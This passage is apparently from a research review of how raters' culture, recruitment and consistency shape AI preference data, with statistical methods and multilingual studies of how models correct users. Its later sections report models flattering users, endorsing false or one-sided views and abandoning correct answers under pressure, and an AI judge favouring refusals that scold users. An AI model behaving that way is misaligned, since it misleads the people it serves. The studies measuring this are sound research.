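Contrasting responses from one model taught the preference much better than ordinary responses from 21 models. Training on the ordinary responses still taught the model something, since it scored 67.6 per cent for self-expression values, so the researchers' description of that training as a failure is a little too strong. Contrasting responses did worse than ordinary ones when the researchers merely showed the smaller model ten examples of a preference for survival values. It scored 42.8 per cent with contrasting responses and 49.4 per cent with those from 21 models.

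GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, so both depend on its interpretation of traditional values, which may differ from that of traditional people. It matched the researchers' labels in about 86 per cent of test cases for one contrast and 78 per cent for the other. The comparison between the three sets is still fair because GPT-4o judged all of them.

### Candidates that are all equally gentle

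The experiment was about values, but the same algebra applies to frankness. Suppose all four candidate responses to the meal-delivery plan praise its energy and then suggest reconsidering the price. A rater who wants to hear "you lose two euros on every box" has no such response to choose. If raters in Brazil and France then make similar choices, the developer might conclude that the two countries agree about criticism, even though the raters had no chance to show any disagreement. The trained model would also stay gentle, even if most raters wanted blunter criticism.

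Asking a model for answers that reflect diverse values can unintentionally produce some variety in frankness. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", its ordinary answers all began "Of course!" Its deliberately contrasting answers included one that suggested the user might need a break and another that recommended working for just five minutes and warned that "chatting might be another way to delay". A rater's choice between these two is some evidence of whether they welcome being challenged.

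In the direct test described in the opening section, every response reports the same fault. An instruction to be diverse cannot replace this test, because a model given only that instruction may write one response that approves of the plan and another that rejects it. Raters' votes would then reflect both their opinion of the price and their opinion of blunt language.

### The raters of Community Alignment

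The researchers used contrasting responses to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. A vendor recruited the raters and paid them $28 to $90 an hour. At each turn of a conversation, the raters chose among four responses, first for requests supplied by the researchers and then for requests of their own. The instructions told them to follow their personal opinion and ignore what the company might want.

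The largest group of raters, 1,192 people, came from India, and the smallest, 505, came from France. The Indian group was 69 per cent male, and 74 per cent of its members were under 35. The researchers therefore also selected a subset of 2,215 people who roughly match each country's mix of age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance education. Every rater needed some English, because the instructions were in English and raters explained some of their choices in English. Although the dataset is multilingual, its Brazilian and Italian raters, for example, may have had more contact with the manners of English speakers than most people in their countries.

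### Wide recruitment and high agreement in HelpSteer3

HelpSteer3's raters came from 77 countries and regions, but they were unevenly distributed. In the general part of the dataset, 85 per cent of raters were in the United States, Britain or Canada. Many raters in the programming part were in India, Egypt or the United States. China was the most common location in the multilingual part, where raters judged responses in 13 languages. A rater's country is therefore closely tied to the kind of request they judged, and often to its language, so a simple comparison of countries would be misleading.

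Wang and colleagues report very high agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 for the whole dataset and 0.86 for the multilingual part. Weighted kappa has the same 0-to-1 scale as the agreement scores in the 12-country study and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. However, these figures describe the data after filtering, which itself guarantees a good deal of agreement.

Suppose five people compare the two responses to the meal-delivery plan from the opening section, on a scale from −3 (the blunt Response A is much better) to 3 (the gentle Response B is much better). They answer −3, −3, −2, 2 and 3. The procedure keeps the three closest verdicts (−3, −3 and −2), averages them and rounds the result to −3. The published preference is that A is much better, and it doesn't reflect the two people who preferred B. If only three people had judged the responses and answered −3, −2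 and 2, the researchers would have discarded the pair. They explain that such wide disagreement suggests either that raters missed something or that the task was "overly subjective". Choosing between two criticisms that differ only in tone could easily be subjective in this way.

An earlier NVIDIA dataset illustrates how much such procedures matter. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that agreement on a response's helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the first round of collection to 0.706 after improvements to the process, and to 0.791 after filtering. When Zhang and colleagues restored the excluded items and looked at which response each rater preferred, agreement was only 0.389. The figures measure slightly different things, but they suggest that raters disagree far more than published scores imply. Differences between countries cannot explain this disagreement, because all of HelpSteer2's raters were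 based in the United States.

HelpSteer3's guidelines probably increased agreement further. They rank the qualities raters should consider, with overall helpfulness first, followed by correctness and clarity. If a question rests on a false premise, raters should generally prefer the response that addresses the mistake, but the guidelines contain no rule about how tactful the correction should be. Raters also had to skip requests for financial advice, so they might never have seen the meal-delivery plan.

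The short justifications that raters wrote reflect these priorities. About half contain a word linked to correctness, such as "accurate" or "wrong", and about half contain one linked to clarity. Wang and colleagues had no category for tone, and counted "direct" as a sign of clarity. The guidelines told raters to avoid first-person statements such as "I think that...", which made it hard to say that a response felt rude. Guidelines and filtering removed some disagreement, but nobody can tell from the published preferences how much of that disagreement was cultural.

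### Disputes over style and refusals

Zhang and colleagues classified contested pairs by hand and found that length was the most common cause of disagreement. It contributed to disagreement in 38 per cent of the contested pairs they sampled from MultiPref, a dataset with 189 English-speaking raters, and in 44 per cent of those from HelpSteer2. Formatting and artistic taste were also common causes. The classification scheme has no category for how a response criticises the user.

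The category for pairs in which both responses decline the user's request may include some cases of criticism. It accounted for 20 per cent of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2. In one example, raters disagreed about two responses to a user who asked why Latinos are privileged. One response says that Latinos, like everyone, can experience both privilege and oppression. The other apologises and then says outright that the assumption is wrong. This is very close to a choice between indirect pushback and explicit refutation.

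On pairs of refusals that had divided human raters, an AI judge chose the refusal that criticised the user's request or morals 65 per cent of the time and the one that did not 25 per cent of the time. A developer who replaced human raters with such a judge could make a model more likely to scold users.

The researchers also built reward models that predict a range of likely scores for each response instead of one number. Given one contested and one uncontested pair from MultiPref, the best of these models would identify the contested pair about 62 per cent of the time, while a standard reward model would do slightly worse than guessing. A developer could use such a model to find divisive criticisms and review them by hand, but could not tell from it which raters were on which side, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare raters by country.

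### Re-analysing the data for criticism

The datasets differ in how useful they would be for a study of criticism:

| Dataset | Information about raters | Raters' own words | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | None attached to individual choices | None | No way to compare raters |
| PRISM | A detailed profile linked to each rating | Comments on whole conversations | Short responses, all in English |
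| Community Alignment | Raters from five countries, many judging the same requests | Explanations for 44 per cent of comparisons | Candidates contrast in values, not frankness |
| HelpSteer3 | Share of raters from each country in each part | A short justification of each preference | Guidelines and filtering |

Community Alignment is the best candidate for comparing how raters from different countries judge criticism. A researcher could search it for sets of responses in which one challenges the user and another is gentler, then have speakers of each language rate how direct and how accurate the responses are. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied to the dataset could help with the search. Comparisons between countries would need to adjust for the responses' length and accuracy.

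The roughly 100,000 written explanations could help distinguish how raters interpreted a response from how they valued it. A rater who rejects a hedged response because it "doesn't mention the problem" has read it differently from one who calls it "too soft". In one published example, a rater praises a response for its "measured advice" and for recognising that each child develops at their own pace. Such explanations are more informative than votes, though people may invent reasons after choosing. Explanations written in English can also be misread. The Italian word *educato* means "polite", so an Italian rater who calls a response "educated" may be praising its manners.

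The shared requests may include few that call for criticism. The researchers excluded politics, physical health and emotional health from the requests they supplied, and many of their examples ask the model to write something new instead of assessing the user's work. Requests that raters wrote themselves may invite more criticism, but usually only one person judged each of them. It is also unclear whether people in different countries saw equivalent responses. If the model wrote new responses in each language, French and Brazilian raters could have voted differently because they read different texts.

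PRISM is a useful second test because its conversations about controversial subjects probably contain many disagreements between user and model, and its sliders record how strongly people felt. Researchers have re-analysed PRISM's safety ratings, and a study of criticism could use the same participant profiles. Participants rarely judged identical responses, but Kirk and colleagues found groups of near-identical requests, including one in which seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists. A study could compare reactions within these groups after adjusting for each person's average score.

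The least confounded comparison in Community Alignment may be between Americans and the Indian raters who worked in English. If both groups saw the same candidate responses, translation could not explain a difference in their votes. An analysis would still need to adjust for age differences, and the Indian group would include only people more proficient in English than in Hindi.

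## Statistical tests for cultural differences in ratings

Two groups of raters from the same country would rarely give identical ratings, so a gap between countries is evidence of a cultural difference only if it is larger than this ordinary variation and the groups rated comparable material. Most studies that have tested for such a gap are about hate speech, offensive comments or unsafe chatbot replies, and one is about politeness. None measured reactions to criticism, but their methods would work for that too.

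### Countries compared with random groups

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) introduced CREHate, a set of 1,580 English-language posts. Five people from each of Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled every post "hate" or "non-hate", and the majority vote in each country became that country's label. All five countries' labels matched on 56.2 per cent of the posts.

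That figure makes the countries look more different than they are, because small groups from a single country would often disagree too. To measure this, the researchers repeatedly drew two random groups of five from the 25 labels on each post, ignoring nationality. The random groups agreed on about 81 per cent of posts, while pairs of countries agreed on 78.8 per cent on average. Nationality therefore added only about two percentage points to a disagreement rate of 19 per cent. Singapore and South Africa agreed on 74 per cent of posts, while Australia and Britain agreed on 83.7 per cent, more than the random groups did.

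Two of the researchers also read 400 of the disputed posts and classified the probable reasons for the disagreement. Sarcasm was the most common, followed by personal opinions on divisive subjects. These were their own interpretations, and they agreed only moderately in their first classifications. Still, sarcasm resembles hedged criticism in that readers have to notice that the writer means more than the literal words.

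### Raters, items and countries in one model

Majority votes discard much of the information in the ratings. A multilevel model keeps it by estimating how far raters and items each depart from the average:

$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + u_i + v_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $H_{ij}$ is the rating that rater $i$ gives item $j$, $\beta_0$ is the overall average, $u_i$ is the rater's general tendency to score high or low, $v_j$ is the item's tendency to attract high or low scores, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains. Suppose helpfulness ratings average 3.0, and a rater who usually scores half a point above average reads a response that usually scores one point below average. The model predicts 3.0 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 2.5. If the rater gives the response a 3, the remaining 0.5 is noise, or something specific to this rater and this response.

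The rater term prevents the common error of treating 35 ratings from one strict person as independent, as if they came from 35 people. An analysis that makes this error will find "significant" differences between groups far too often.

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, fitted a model of this kind to ratings of social media comments by 4,309 people in 21 countries. Everyone read English well, and at least three people from each of eight regions rated every comment. On a scale starting at 0 for "not offensive at all", participants from Arab countries averaged 1.19 and those from Oceania 0.80. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly.

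Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 per cent of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9 per cent for country and 0.7 per cent for region. With about 150,000 ratings, even a small average difference is statistically significant, but a rater's country is a poor guide to how that person will judge a comment. Personal values were more informative. Participants who scored one point above their country's average on a measure of concern about hurting others rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. Country averages on that measure had no significant effect, although a study of 21 countries could easily miss such an effect.

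Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language. Regional differences were somewhat smaller in that half but did not disappear, so different ideas of what "offensive" means probably explain only part of these differences.

Quality checks can remove real disagreement along with careless work. Davani and colleagues excluded anyone who found any of five supposedly harmless comments offensive. One of these was "Don't be so hard on yourself. Your life will go on." A rater who marked it offensive may have read it carefully and found it presumptuous from a stranger. An experiment on criticism would need quality checks with factual answers, such as which of two responses mentions the price.

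### Cultural zones in eight safety datasets

Country is also confounded with age, gender and ethnicity. If a study's Indian raters are mostly young men and its British raters are mostly older women, a gap between them may have little to do with country. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) tested whether culture still helps explain ratings once the statistical model includes these attributes. Their search found 1,062 candidate records, but only eight datasets included both raters' demographics and some information about where the raters came from. The eight include CREHate, PRISM and the data from the 21-country study, so the analysis partly reuses the same evidence.

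They grouped countries into cultural zones according to answers to the World Values Survey and shared history. The Philippines, for example, belongs to the Latin American zone. In simplified form, their model is:

$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_D D_i + \beta_C C_i + u_i + v_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

$D_i$ is the rater's age, gender and, where available, ethnicity, and $C_i$ is the rater's cultural zone. The researchers fitted the model with and without $C_i$ and used a likelihood ratio test to check whether including it improved the fit by more than would be expected by chance. They adjusted for multiple comparisons because they ran the test on eight datasets.

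Cultural zone improved predictions beyond demographics in six of the eight datasets. The exceptions were a set of AI-generated images and a hate speech dataset in which 97 per cent of raters came from one zone. Cultural zone alone reduced the variance between raters (the variance of $u_i$) by an average of 5.08 per cent, and adding it to a model with demographics reduced it by 4.64 per cent. These reductions are small. If the standard deviation of raters' general strictness were 0.50 points, a 5 per cent cut in variance would lower it to about 0.49.

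Two of the six datasets provide weaker evidence because their raters judged different material. In one, raters from each culture judged their own set of images, and in PRISM each person judged their own conversations, so a gap between zones could come from the material. The first of these datasets also had by far the largest reduction, 18.5 per cent, and without it the average falls from 4.64 to 2.7 per cent. In the remaining four, people from different countries judged the same items, and the reductions ranged from 1.1 per cent in CREHate to 6.5 per cent in a set of chatbot conversations rated by Americans and Indians.

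### Items that only one group considers unsafe

A small average effect can hide large disagreements about particular items. Saakyan and colleagues looked for these by dividing countries into four quadrants, according to whether their values are traditional or secular and whether they emphasise survival or self-expression. They called an item culturally sensitive if it was more likely than not that most people in exactly one quadrant would consider it unsafe. The score for quadrant $q$ is:

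$$S_q = P_q \prod_{r \neq q} (1 - P_r)$$

$P_q$ is the probability that a majority in quadrant $q$ would call the item unsafe, given the votes so far. In one example, a comment attacking the Catholic Church offended all five raters from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant and none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive one. The method converts these votes into probabilities of 0.984 and 0.002. With only those two quadrants, the score would be 0.98, above the threshold of 0.5.

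About 10 per cent of items passed that threshold in most of the datasets. Without raters from the relevant quadrant, the pool would probably have labelled these items safe. When the researchers raised the threshold to 0.7, the average rate fell to about 3 per cent.

Chance can produce many such items when few people vote, and the method accepts a quadrant with only three raters. Suppose half of people everywhere would call an item unsafe, and three raters from each of two quadrants judge it. The item will pass the 0.5 threshold if the quadrants' counts of "unsafe" votes differ by at least two, which happens 22 per cent of the time. At 0.7 the rate falls to 3 per cent. Chance is a less likely explanation for the conversations rated by Americans and Indians, which had about 52 raters each, because 7.5 per cent of them passed even the stricter threshold. A comparison with random groups, like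 the one for CREHate, would show how much of the 10 per cent is cultural.

Differences in how groups use rating scales could also inflate the figure. In most of the datasets with rating scales, the researchers counted any score above "completely safe" as a vote for unsafe. A group that avoids the bottom of the scale would therefore appear to judge more content unsafe than other groups do.

### Models in place of raters

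Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether models could predict how raters from each quadrant would judge items. They trained two models on the human ratings and instructed two others, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to judge as a person from each quadrant would. On two datasets, the models did better than a rule that called every item unsafe. The models did not consistently beat the rule on the data from the 21-country study, the only one of the three datasets with all four quadrants. For two of the quadrants, every model did about as well as the rule or worse.

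Naming a country doesn't seem to help much either. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether posts were hateful, its answers matched the Singaporean majority 74.7 per cent of the time. Adding "in Singapore" to the question lowered the figure to 73.3 per cent. GPT-4 is old and the four models in the later study were small, so stronger models may do better.

The trained models were more useful for deciding which items people should judge. Given equal numbers of culturally sensitive items and items that every quadrant considered safe, the better model scored 0.72 on a measure that balances missed items against false alarms, compared with 0.67 for labelling every item sensitive. The models did not transfer well from one dataset to another.

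### The interaction between culture and manner

All these tests ask whether one group gives higher scores than another. For criticism, that is the wrong question, because scale use alone can produce such a gap. The question is whether the advantage of direct over indirect wording differs between groups, which requires an interaction term:

$$Y_{ijm} = \beta_0 + \beta_M M + \beta_C C_i + \beta_{MC}(M \times C_i) + u_i + w_i M + v_j + \epsilon_{ijm}$$

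$Y_{ijm}$ is rater $i$'s score for the criticism of fault $j$ written in manner $m$. $M$ is 1 for direct wording and 0 for indirect wording, and $C_i$ is 1 for raters in group B and 0 for those in group A. $w_i$ allows raters in the same group to differ in how much they like directness. Every fault should appear in both manners, as in the direct test from the opening section.

The table shows group A's average scores and two possible results for group B:

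| Group | Direct | Indirect | Direct minus indirect | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.5 | +0.5 | 3.75 |
| B, if only scale use differs | 4.6 | 4.1 | +0.5 | 4.35 |
| B, if the preference differs | 4.1 | 4.6 | −0.5 | 4.35 |

Group A's scores give $\beta_0 = 3.5$ and $\beta_M = 0.5$. In the first result for group B, both scores are 0.6 points higher than group A's, so $\beta_C = 0.6$. The interaction is the difference between the two groups' preferences for directness:

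$$\beta_{MC} = (4.6 - 4.1) - (4.0 - 3.5) = 0$$

In the second result, $\beta_C$ is 1.1, the gap between the groups for indirect wording, and the interaction is:

$$\beta_{MC} = (4.1 - 4.6) - (4.0 - 3.5) = -1.0$$

A model with a term for culture but none for manner would estimate the same gap of 0.6 in both cases, because group B's overall average is 4.35 in each. A model with a term for manner but none for culture would estimate the same average of 4.05 for direct and indirect wording in the second case, if the two groups were the same size. A developer might then wrongly conclude that nobody cares about manner.

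Raters can use a scale very differently even when they rank things in the same order. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, the four raters' median harm scores ranged from 2 to 4, but the raters ranked the categories of harm almost identically (correlation of 0.99).

The interaction removes a uniform shift in scores, but not the effect of one group using more of the scale. If group B used more of the scale and scored the direct response 4.5 and the other 3.5, the interaction would be +0.5 even though both groups preferred direct wording. Using more of the scale cannot change which response a group prefers, so opposite preferences are much stronger evidence of a cultural difference than preferences that differ only in degree.

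In a forced choice, the uniform shift $\beta_C$ cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula, which leaves $\beta_M + \beta_{MC}C_i$. If the numbers in the second result were rewards, group A would choose the direct version 62 per cent of the time and group B 38 per cent.

Estimating an interaction takes many raters. Suppose individual preferences for directness have a standard deviation of one point, and each person judges enough pairs to measure their preference precisely. With five raters per group, as in the 12-country study of AI behaviour, the standard error of the interaction is 0.63, so even an estimate of −1.0 could be due to chance. With 25 per group, it is 0.28. A researcher would need about 390 raters per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an interaction of 0.2. Saakyan and colleagues tested a different interaction, whether the effects of age, gender and ethnicity varied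 between cultural zones, and found clear evidence only in the largest of their eight datasets.

### Politeness ratings within the United States

National averages also hide differences in how people within a country judge manners. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, by Pei and Jurgens, describes POPQUORN, a dataset that includes 25,042 politeness ratings that 506 people in the United States gave to work emails. Raters imagined that each email came from a colleague and scored it from 1 to 5. Some emails were originals from the energy company Enron, and others were versions that a separate group of participants had rewritten to be more polite.

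Black raters scored the same emails 0.19 points higher than Asian raters did. People with college degrees scored them about 0.15 points lower than those with only a high school education. People aged 50 to 54 scored them about 0.3 points higher than those under 26. Rewriting the emails had a larger effect, raising the average score from 2.8 to 3.6.

The analysis adjusted for differences between emails but had no term for individual raters, each of whom judged 50 emails, so its tests overstate the significance of its results. If differences in raters' strictness accounted for a fifth of the remaining variation, the correct standard errors would be about three times as large as those reported. The reported difference of 0.04 points between women and men would no longer be significant, though some of the larger differences might remain so.

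Pei and Jurgens compared the groups' overall scores, so their results do not show whether the groups used the scale differently or responded differently to polite wording. Their published data include both original and softened emails. An analyst could help to answer this question by testing whether softening the emails raised younger and older raters' scores by the same amount. The test would only measure perceived politeness, since nobody asked the raters which email they would rather receive.

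### Translation, recruitment and country labels

Even a reliable interaction may have a cause other than culture. Translation is an obvious possibility, because "might" and "perhaps" have no exact equivalents in many languages. Suppose that people in two countries value directness equally, at 0.25 points for each step on a directness scale. If the two English versions are two steps apart but their translations are only one step apart, people who read the English will prefer the more direct version by 0.5 points, and people who read the translations will prefer it by 0.25. The interaction of −0.25 would come entirely from the translation. Native speakers could rate the directness of each version beforehand, and the researcher could discard pairs whose difference in directness is not the same in both languages.

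CREHate and the 21-country study avoided translation by using English throughout. But people read a second language differently from their first, and research cited by Pei and Jurgens found that raters' agreement about politeness depended on whether they were native speakers. Randomly assigning bilingual raters to one of their languages, as in the experiment with Thai employees, separates the effect of language from that of nationality.

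Recruitment can produce differences too. Lee and colleagues recruited their British, Australian and South African raters through Prolific, their Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk and their Singaporeans through Tictag. Singapore's labels differed most from the others, so the platform may explain part of the gap. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because American and British raters also came from different platforms, yet their labels matched better than those of random groups.

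The Chinese participants in the study by Davani and colleagues pose a similar problem. They rated comments as much less offensive than people elsewhere did, with an average below 0.6, but two thirds of them were between 30 and 50 years old, a larger share than in any other country. The researchers could not tell whether the low ratings reflected a Chinese norm or an unusual group of participants. When they excluded China, differences between regions remained, but the tendency of countries culturally closer to the United States to report less offence became statistically significant (p = 0.005 instead of 0.18).

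Very small pools of raters cannot support conclusions about a country. For *DIASAFETY-CC*, Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar asked three Nigerian and three Indian volunteers to judge 1,095 chatbot exchanges that an earlier project had labelled. Four of the six lived outside their country of birth. Under the new labels, 959 exchanges were unsafe, compared with 501 before, but three votes out of six were enough to label an exchange unsafe. The volunteers' written reasons are more useful than the totals. When a chatbot praised a user's racist argument, several faulted it for agreeing, and one Nigerian volunteer wrote that it "should have educated the user".

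Country is a crude proxy for culture even when recruitment is sound, and using it encourages claims about national character. It can also mean country of birth, country of residence or nationality. In PRISM, Saakyan and colleagues found that country of birth predicted safety ratings slightly better than country of residence, perhaps because recent migrants keep earlier habits. In the set of AI-generated images, adding country of birth to a model without other demographics improved its predictions, but adding nationality did not. The researchers warn that people with several nationalities may report the one that earns the best pay on crowd-working sites.

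Results also depend on how an analyst groups the countries. PRISM's ratings differed significantly between cultural zones (p = 0.003) but not between the four broader quadrants (p = 0.73). In CREHate, before adjustment for demographics, ratings differed significantly between quadrants but not between zones. An analyst who tries several groupings is more likely to find a significant difference by chance, so a study of criticism should specify its grouping before anyone looks at the ratings.

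### Raters who contradict themselves

Some raters score the same response differently on different occasions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM for cases in which one person had scored an identical response more than once. One participant gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The second case may reflect a real conflict, since the answer can seem either balanced or evasive. Hedged criticism can be read in the same two ways, so the same rater might consider it tactful one day and useless another.

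The researchers also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests. The more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13.2 points higher on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that difference, although the paper's abstract describes the full difference as the effect of filtering.

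Inconsistency probably does not explain all of the 18.6 per cent, because removing the same number of raters at random would also reverse some close votes. A rater who marks almost everything as extremely harmful will look consistent because the scale has no higher scores, and this may partly explain why consistent raters seemed stricter. The finding still shows that a dataset's labels can depend heavily on which raters the developer keeps.

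If one pool contains more inconsistent raters than another, the difference can look cultural. Suppose that attentive raters in both groups prefer direct criticism by 0.5 points, but 40 per cent of group B score at random. The random raters' preferences average zero, so group B's overall preference falls to 0.3 and the interaction is −0.2, even though attentive raters in both groups have the same preference. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms, so a developer cannot correct for it by adjusting for age or education. Giving every rater a few pairs twice would show whether one pool is less reliable.

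Repeating pairs would not reveal that raters understand the question differently, because each rater may still answer consistently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, a difference in their ratings reflects how they read the question as much as how they judge the response. Psychologists call this a failure of measurement invariance. If raters' readings differ by country, they can produce an interaction of any size between country and bluntness, since a blunt response may be more informative and a gentle one more supportive. A researcher could ask separately how informative and how supportive each response is, and interview a few raters in each country about what they took the words to mean.

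## How models criticise and correct in different languages

Companies seldom publish the preference data behind their chatbots, but anyone can test the finished models. If Hindi-speaking raters rewarded gentler criticism than English-speaking raters did, a model trained on their choices might criticise more gently in Hindi. Models correct people differently in different languages, but raters' preferences are only one of several possible causes.

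### Four types of phrase

Besides its experiment with 300 participants, *Pushback in a Haystack* contains a larger analysis of what models write when a user has stated something false. Earlier studies usually gave each response one label, such as sycophantic or not. The researchers behind *Pushback in a Haystack* instead marked individual phrases as explicit refutation, indirect pushback, praise of the statement, or confirmation that it is at least partly true:

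| Type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Explicit refutation | "is false" (English), "made a serious mistake" (Yoruba) |
| Indirect pushback | "is rather improbable" (German), "I would like to correct one small thing" (Hindi) |
| Praise | "excellent and insightful" (English), "very profound" (Chinese) |
| Confirmation | "validates your finding" (English), "close to the truth" (Yoruba) |

The researchers created 537 false statements for each of five languages (English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba) by filling in exam questions with wrong answers. They tested seven models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 E4B, Mistral Small 4, Aya Expanse 32B and two sizes of Qwen 3.5) from five companies. In some prompts, the user only asked whether the statement was true. In others, a student asked for search terms or a professor asked for academic papers about it. Some of the student and professor prompts attributed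 the statement to a source such as a textbook or a friend.

Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, marked the phrases. To check its work, two native speakers of each language labelled 200 lines. On a 0-to-1 scale, the two speakers' agreement with each other ranged from 0.80 to 0.89 across languages, while the model's agreement with them ranged from 0.67 in Yoruba to 0.78 in English. The model had the most difficulty identifying indirect pushback, scoring below 0.6 in Yoruba, so comparisons of indirectness between languages are less certain than comparisons of praise.

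Across all languages, 65.3 per cent of the responses to students and professors contained some pushback. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most of the responses that pushed back did so only indirectly. Four of the models (Gemini, Gemma and both versions of Qwen) used explicit refutation less often in these three languages than in English. For five of the seven models, Hindi responses contained the most praise.

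The indirectness fits the usual description of Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba speakers as high-context communicators, but the researchers call the praise counterintuitive. Sociolinguists report that compliments are common in American English, while praise is more conditional in South and East Asia. But the South Asian study the researchers cite is about how parents praise their children, which is a poor guide to how an assistant should address a professor.

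The wording of the Hindi prompts may also have made praise more likely. They asked for material on "the following topic", while the English prompts introduced the statement without calling it a topic. A model can call a topic "very important", the paper's example of Hindi praise, without endorsing what the user said about it. The labelling instructions allow praise of "your topic" to count.

### Conflicting rates of sycophancy

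Studies that measure sycophancy by language disagree about which languages it is worst in, partly because they define it differently. The largest, *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026), tested six open models in 38 languages. Nineteen were high-resource, meaning they have plenty of training text, and 14 were low-resource, including Hindi and Tamil. The researchers call the other five, such as Khmer and Lao, "zero-shot" because they are almost absent from the data used to train models to follow instructions.

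The researchers supplied two fixed replies to each of 4,950 prompts per language, so the models did not have to write their own. One reply endorsed the user's view and the other disagreed or refused. The researchers counted a model as sycophantic if it gave the endorsing reply a higher average probability per token (a word or fragment of a word).

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
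|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, which is designed for Indian languages, show almost no difference between high- and low-resource languages. The other models pick the endorsing reply more often in low-resource languages, but guesswork may explain some of the increase. A model that understood nothing would pick that reply about half the time, and most of the rates rise towards 50 per cent. Guesswork does not easily explain why several models exceeded 70 per cent on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. However, endorsing replies may repeat more of the user's words, so a model could assign them a higher probability even if it had not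 understood the prompt.

Sattigeri (2026), in *Extending Beacon to Hindi*, also found more sycophancy in Hindi than in English. Four open models chose between an accurate answer and one that agreed with the user, for 50 English prompts and 50 culturally adapted Hindi prompts. They chose the agreeing answer 16 to 22 per cent of the time in Hindi and 0 to 8 per cent in English. Sattigeri also gave one model, Qwen 2.5-Coder-7B, literal Hindi translations of the English prompts. It chose the agreeing answer for none of the English prompts, one of the literal translations and eight of the adapted prompts.

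The adaptation mostly made the Hindi more formal, for example by replacing an everyday phrase for "I think" with a weightier one for "I believe". The result is therefore better evidence about register than about Indian culture, and it comes from only seven prompts in one model. Some of the questions are also doubtful. In one, the user correctly says that India has 28 states, and the supposedly sycophantic answer is that it has "only 28 states". The reported rates of human agreement about the right answers equal 100 per cent minus each model's sycophancy rate, which suggests that they reflect the models' choices rather than people's.

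A study of medical questions seems to show the reverse. In *Safer in Translation?*, Palnitkar, Suresh and colleagues (2025) took 500 questions about cancer, each containing a false assumption, and translated them into five Indian languages. GPT-4o fully corrected the assumption in 84.5 per cent of the Hindi questions and 5.8 per cent of the English ones. But the researchers took the English figure from an earlier study and warn that it is not directly comparable. The questions were also designed to mislead models in English, and translation may have made the false assumptions easier to spot. Comparisons among the Indian languages are more reliable, although each language had only one translator. GPT-3.5 Turbo corrected the assumption in 47.5 per cent of the Hindi questions and 10 per cent of the Tamil ones, whereas the stronger GPT-4o corrected it in 78 to 86 per cent of the questions in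 all five languages.

In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026) told three commercial models that a friend held a certain view on climate change, abortion, feminism or atheism, asked for the model's stance, and counted how often it agreed. Out of 353 opinions, GPT-4o mini agreed with 160 in Arabic and 63 in English, and Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed with 73 in Arabic and 11 in English. Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed most often in French (153) and Chinese (151).

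These counts do not show whether a model would also have agreed with the opposite opinion, so they cannot separate sycophancy from views the model already tends to express. *ELEPHANT* (2025) used a stricter test, in which models read both sides of personal conflicts. The models endorsed whichever side the user took in 48 per cent of cases.

### Correct answers abandoned under pressure

A model may accept a false claim because it cannot answer the question correctly or because it gives way under pressure. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, separated these cases by first asking each question without pressure. They used 100 questions about common misconceptions and 100 exam questions, in English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. They then challenged the model's answer in four ways, including telling it to reconsider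 and saying that most people disagreed. They measured true sycophancy as the share of initially correct answers that the model abandoned.

Qwen 2.5 7B was most accurate in English but also gave way most often in English:

| | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions: correct at first | 70% | 60% |
| Misconceptions: correct answers abandoned | 64% | 10% |
| Exam questions: correct at first | 73% | 52% |
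| Exam questions: correct answers abandoned | 63% | 25% |

Llama 3.1 8B abandoned most correct answers in Russian. GPT-5.4 mini abandoned correct answers most often in English on misconceptions (26 per cent) and in Japanese on exam questions (30 per cent). All three models received the same Japanese challenges, so an unusually mild translation cannot by itself explain why Qwen tended to keep its correct answers in Japanese.

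When a model changed a wrong initial answer, the new one was correct 40 to 45 per cent of the time, so just counting changed answers would have been misleading.

### Competence, pretraining text and prompt wording

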